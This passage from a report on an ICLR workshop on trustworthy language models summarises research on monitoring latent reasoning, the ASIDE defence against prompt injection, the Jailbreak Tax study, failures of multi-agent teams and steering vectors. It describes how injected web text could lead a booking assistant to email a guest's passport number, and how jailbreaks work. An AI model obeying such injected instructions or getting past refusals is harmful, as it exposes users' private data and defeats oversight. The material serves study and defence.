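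The paper later appeared at NeurIPS, and other groups have built similar models. *Gated Recurrent Transformers* (2026) cites an October 2025 paper that Bengio co-wrote.

This is a drawback for anyone who wants to check a model by reading its reasoning. Suppose a booking assistant finds a web page that asks for a guest's passport number. If the assistant writes "the page tells me to send the number, so I will", a person or a monitoring program can step in before it emails the number. If it reaches the same decision through repeated layers, the intermediate steps are lists of 5,280 numbers for each piece of text, and the first readable sign may be the email itself. Geiping and colleagues hoped their method would capture kinds of reasoning that are hard to put into words, but such reasoning is also hard to supervise.

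Written reasoning isn't a complete record either, since a model can leave out what influenced its answer. The internal states can also be partly interpreted. Geiping and colleagues found that the states moved in circles during numerical problems and that, in one unsafe question, they took longest to settle at the word "wronged". Such patterns show where the model does more work, but not what it concludes. A check like CaMeL's would still work, because it examines the address on the email rather than the model's reasons for sending it.

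## The accepted papers and what became of them

ICLR's conference schedule lists 99 accepted papers. The workshop's own website lists 98, with 49 each in *Poster Session 1* (2025) and *Poster Session 2* (2025). "MASAN", a paper on models that process both images and text, is missing from the website.

Eight of the papers also had talks of about ten minutes each, four in *Oral Presentations 1* (2025) and four in *Oral Presentations 2* (2025). One of the eight is numbered 121, so the organisers probably received at least 121 submissions and accepted at most about 82% of them.

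### Themes

The organisers did not group the papers by theme, so the groups below are this report's own, based mostly on titles. The counts are approximate because many papers would fit in two groups. For example, a benchmark for agents could count under agents or evaluation.

| Main theme | Papers | Typical subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks and defences | 25 | jailbreaks, filters, training models to refuse |
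| Interpretability and steering | 24 | internal signals, explanations, changing behaviour from inside |
| Privacy, memorisation and unlearning | 12 | membership inference, private data, removing knowledge |
| Reliability and uncertainty | 10 | hallucination, confidence, declining to answer |
| Evaluation and benchmarks | 8 | secure code, fact-checking, LLMs as judges |
| Fairness and languages | 8 | bias, dialects, safety outside English |
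| Agents | 6 | tool errors, teams of agents, monitoring |
| Other | 6 | AI companions, prompt compression |

Robustness and interpretability were the most common of the eight topics in the call for papers, and together they account for about half the papers. Unlearning was listed as a separate topic, but only roughly three papers are mainly about it.

Regulation was the topic least represented among the accepted papers. No title contains the word "regulation", "law" or "policy". The closest papers are probably "Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI" and "Justified Trust in AI Fairness Assessment using Existing Metadata Entities", since a regulator might well ask for such tests and assessments. None of the invited speakers was a law scholar.

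A longer-running workshop offers a comparison. TrustNLP, on trustworthy language processing, has met every year since 2021 alongside computational linguistics conferences. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *From Interpretability to Control*, sorted all 144 papers in its proceedings, and allowed a paper to count under several themes:

| Theme at TrustNLP | 2021–22 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
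| Fairness and bias | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| Robustness and attacks | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Privacy | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics and safety | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Truthfulness | 0 | 14 | 13 |
| Explainability | 9 | 2 | 13 |

Gupta and colleagues describe a shift from fairness and interpretability towards controlling what models do. Their counts only partly support this. Fairness and explainability dominated the first two years, and robustness and truthfulness emerged as topics in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. But fairness has held steady since then, and explainability returned in 2026 after almost disappearing. Gupta and colleagues argue that the return fits this shift because the newer explainability papers intervene inside a model instead of describing its decisions afterwards, so interpretability has itself become a way of controlling models.

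The ICLR workshop had two dozen papers on interpretability and steering, and far more on privacy than TrustNLP, which had two on explainability that year. The most likely reason is that ICLR attracts people who study neural networks for their own sake. Gupta and colleagues warn that their findings may not apply to ICLR.

### ASIDE: marking data inside the model

ASIDE, one of the eight talks, tackles prompt injection by changing the model itself, unlike CaMeL.

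An LLM first turns each token, a word or part of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. The word "send" has the same embedding in a customer's request as in a hotel's web page. The model has to infer from the context whether the word is part of an instruction or just some text.

Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, gave every token two possible embeddings. A token in an instruction keeps its usual one. For a token in the data, the model takes the numbers in pairs and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

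(a, b) → (−b, a)

The pair (3, 1), for example, becomes (−1, 3). The rotation is fixed, so it adds no parameters to train, and it preserves the distances between words. The model can therefore reuse most of its earlier training, though it needs some further training to adapt to the change. The application has to supply the labels. An email program, for instance, would mark the contents of every incoming email as data.

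The team measured the effect with a test from an earlier paper, *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* Suppose a user asks for a summary of a hotel review, and somebody has inserted the sentence "Name the capital of France". A model should obey that sentence if it is in the user's request and ignore it if it is in the review, and it scores well only if it does both. The test has 9,160 pairs of instructions and data.

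In the 2026 version of the paper, ASIDE raised this score by 12 to 44 percentage points across six openly available models, with little change in how well they did ordinary tasks. The comparison was fair because the undefended models also had special markers around the data and a prompt explaining which part was which. None of the training examples contained attacks.

The effect on attacks was smaller and less consistent. On one benchmark of instructions hidden in text, the average attack success rate fell from 14.7% to 4.9%. On another, it fell from 33% to 10% for Mistral 7B but stayed at about 44% for Llama 2 7B. When users themselves tried to make a model break its rules, ASIDE helped on two benchmarks, helped slightly on a third and made no difference on the fourth.

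A further experiment suggests that the rotation is responsible. Zverev and colleagues took a trained ASIDE model and replaced the rotated embeddings of the hidden instructions with ordinary ones. The model then obeyed the instructions almost twice as often.

ASIDE covers only single exchanges in which the application knows which text is data. The models tested had at most 13 billion parameters and no safety training, so the attack rates are weak evidence about commercial products in 2026. The attacks came from existing benchmarks, and an attacker who knew about the rotation might find more effective ones. Zverev and colleagues suggest combining ASIDE with CaMeL, which seems wiser than relying on ASIDE alone.

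*ASIDE* changed after the Singapore workshop and appeared at the main ICLR conference in 2026. In the workshop abstract, the rotation was only the starting point for a separate set of data embeddings, and the results on prompt injection were "competitive". The later version keeps the rotation fixed and reports greater robustness.

### The Jailbreak Tax: are the answers any good?

*The Jailbreak Tax* (Nikolić, Sun and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the answers a model gives after a jailbreak are correct. Jailbreak tests usually measure how often a model stops refusing. Only an expert could check the answers to truly dangerous questions, so the team chose questions in school maths and biology with known answers and made models refuse them.

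They did this by telling the model in its system prompt not to answer, by training it to refuse, or by rewording maths problems so that its existing safety training would make it refuse. For example, they turned "2 apples plus 3 apples" into a sum about bombs. Since odd wording alone might confuse a model, they also wrote versions about unicorns and other harmless oddities, and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form.

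The tax is the share of the model's original accuracy that the jailbreak costs:

tax = (B − J) / B

B is the original model's accuracy, and J is the jailbroken model's accuracy on the questions it agrees to answer. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 93.9% of the school maths problems. If a jailbreak left it solving 47%, the tax would be about 50%.

"The Jailbreak Tax" measures how much accuracy models lose when they are jailbroken. Across eight known jailbreaks, the loss ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Claude 3.5 Haiku, the only model in these tests with its own safety training, lost up to 26%. In one problem, the correct answer was 20 kilograms, but a jailbroken model made a mistake halfway through and answered 7.

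The tax had no clear relation to how often a jailbreak worked. It was no lower for larger models and no higher for harder maths. The refusal training did not cause it either, because the model's accuracy came back when the team simply reversed that training.

A safety test that counts every response other than a refusal as a successful jailbreak will therefore overstate the danger from some jailbreaks. A more worrying mistake is to underestimate what a model could do if misused, which may happen when a company tests it with a jailbreak that makes it less capable. Nikolić and colleagues ask developers to give researchers access to versions without safety training, which would avoid the problem. Developers also cannot treat the jailbreak tax as a safeguard, because some jailbreaks barely reduce the model's capability.

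The percentages are for models from 2024. The measure is easy to apply to newer models, and the team has released its test questions.

### Why teams of agents fail

Some developers split a job among several agents. One might search for flights, another book them and a third check the booking. In *Why Do Multiagent Systems Fail?*, Pan and colleagues (2025) noted that such teams did hardly better than a single agent on common benchmarks, and set out to classify their failures.

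According to the workshop abstract, four experts read records of five systems working on more than 150 tasks and identified 18 kinds of failure. The team also tried two obvious remedies, clearer roles for the agents and a better way of coordinating them, and concluded that these were not enough to fix the failures.

The study then grew. By the time of Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, it covered seven systems, over 200 tasks and six annotators. The version published at NeurIPS 2025 has more than 1,600 annotated records and a shorter list of 14 failures in three groups. With the flight team, they might look like this:

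- *System design*: nobody told the booking agent that there was a budget.
- *Misalignment between agents*: the search agent knew that the passenger uses a wheelchair but did not pass it on.
- *Checking the task*: the last agent confirmed that a booking existed but never looked at the date.

The researchers report that different people applied the classification consistently, with a kappa of 0.88. Kappa measures agreement after allowing for chance. If two people would agree half the time by chance, a kappa of 0.88 means they agreed 94% of the time. The experts worked closely on 150 records, and the team built an LLM judge to label many more.

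Of the four papers described at length here, this one has had the most visible influence. In December 2025 Cemri and colleagues, with researchers at IBM, applied the list to agents that handle faults in computer systems, where earlier tests gave little more than a success rate. *MASIF* (2026), a benchmark for less obvious faults during a run, reuses 1,048 of the records. It also gives a reason to be careful with LLM judges, because two people who checked 45 runs that a model had already labelled found 21 more faults across 11 of them.

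Later work has found the list too short. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) lists 65 types of failure, drawn from published research and from problems reported on the code-sharing site GitHub. About two thirds of its cases fall into types with no equivalent among the 14. The newer list was bound to include more, because it covers the building and maintenance of agent systems as well as their behaviour. The older list still makes finer distinctions about how agents coordinate.

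Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, examined coordination in more detail, using 3,211 failed runs. Most failures came from how the agents reached agreement or failed to correct themselves, and fewer came from first-round mistakes. Many began when the agents first saw each other's answers. A wrong majority could talk an agent out of the right answer. Adding a checker at the end, the natural remedy for the flight team, would come too late to preserve that answer unless it also saw the earlier disagreement.

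### Steering vectors: pushing a model from inside

The fourth paper concerns a cheap way to change how a model behaves. While an LLM processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, its activations. To make a model more honest, say, a researcher records the activations for many questions, once with an honest answer and once with a dishonest one. The average difference is the steering vector:

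s = average of (a⁺ − a⁻)

Here a⁺ stands for the activations with the honest answer and a⁻ for those with the dishonest one. Adding s to the activations while the model runs should make its answers more honest without retraining.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, had already found that steering vectors often work poorly. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, investigated why. They used one model, Llama 2 7B Chat, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about a different behaviour. For each behaviour, they computed vectors from 250 examples and tested them on 500 others.

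On average, the vectors made the desired answer more likely, but for about a third of the test questions they made it less likely. That share ranged from 3% for the easiest behaviour to 50% for the hardest, where steering was no better than chance. The team tried seven ways of writing the example prompts, and none was clearly best.

Steering was more likely to work when the individual differences pointed in similar directions. In an invented model with only two activations, three examples of one behaviour might give the differences (2, 1), (2, 0) and (2, −1). Their average, (2, 0), is close to all three, so adding it should usually help. For another behaviour, the differences might be (2, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2), which average to (0, 0) and have no common direction. Real cases lie in between. Steering also worked better when the activations for the two kinds of answer formed separate clusters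 along the vector.

Anyone who wants to use steering can first test whether the differences point in similar directions. If they don't, a single vector will probably be unreliable, though the test doesn't show what to do instead.

The study tested only one old model and one steering method, which is a narrow basis for its result. However, Tan and colleagues had compared several models and found that the success of steering depended mostly on the behaviour and less on the model, which makes the result more likely to hold for other models. The multiple-choice format is a bigger limitation, since people mostly want to steer free text. The study also measured changes in the likelihood of an answer, and a small shift in the wrong direction may not change the answer the model gives.

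Braun developed the work into a master's thesis at Tübingen, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, finished in June 2025. According to the thesis, steering vectors are unreliable because each one always pushes a model's activations along one straight line, while the model may represent a behaviour in a more complicated way. Gupta and colleagues report that a paper at TrustNLP in 2026 found that changing the activations in a single layer easily destroys a model's recall of a fact but rarely repairs it.

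### Other papers

"BaxBench", by Mark Vero, Niels Mündler and colleagues, tests whether LLMs can write the server side of a web application both correctly and securely. Testing only whether the program works would miss security flaws, such as a login page that works for every honest customer but also lets an attacker read the whole customer database.

Gabriel Chua, Chan Yee and Shaun Khoo presented a method for building guardrails and applied it to off-topic prompts, such as a request for a booking assistant to write a school essay. These requests are harmless, so a filter for dangerous content would let them through.

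"Red Teaming for Trust", by Akash Kundu, Adrianna Tan and colleagues, covers red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system fail) in the Asia-Pacific region. Doing this in several languages and cultures helps fill the gap in companies' own testing that Longpre described in his talk on 22 April.

"Model Evaluations Need Rigorous and Transparent Human Baselines", by Kevin Wei, Patricia Paskov and colleagues, is about the people researchers compare models with. A claim that a model beats doctors means little unless readers know how many doctors took part, what they specialised in and whether they could look things up. These details matter more as models pass more of these comparisons.

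About ten papers, including the talks "Mind the Gap" and "GASP", mainly present attacks, which can help developers find weaknesses before others exploit them. The remaining four talks were:

- "On-Premises LLM Deployment Demands a Middle Path", on protecting both a customer's data and the developer's model when the model runs on the customer's own computers
- "In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence", on how the internal parts that let a model learn from examples in its prompt form during training
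- "StochasTok", on improving a model's grasp of the smaller pieces that make up words
- "Measuring In-Context Computation Complexity via Hidden State Prediction", on estimating how much work a model is doing from its internal states

The last three are basic research on how language models work, and their connection with trust is indirect.
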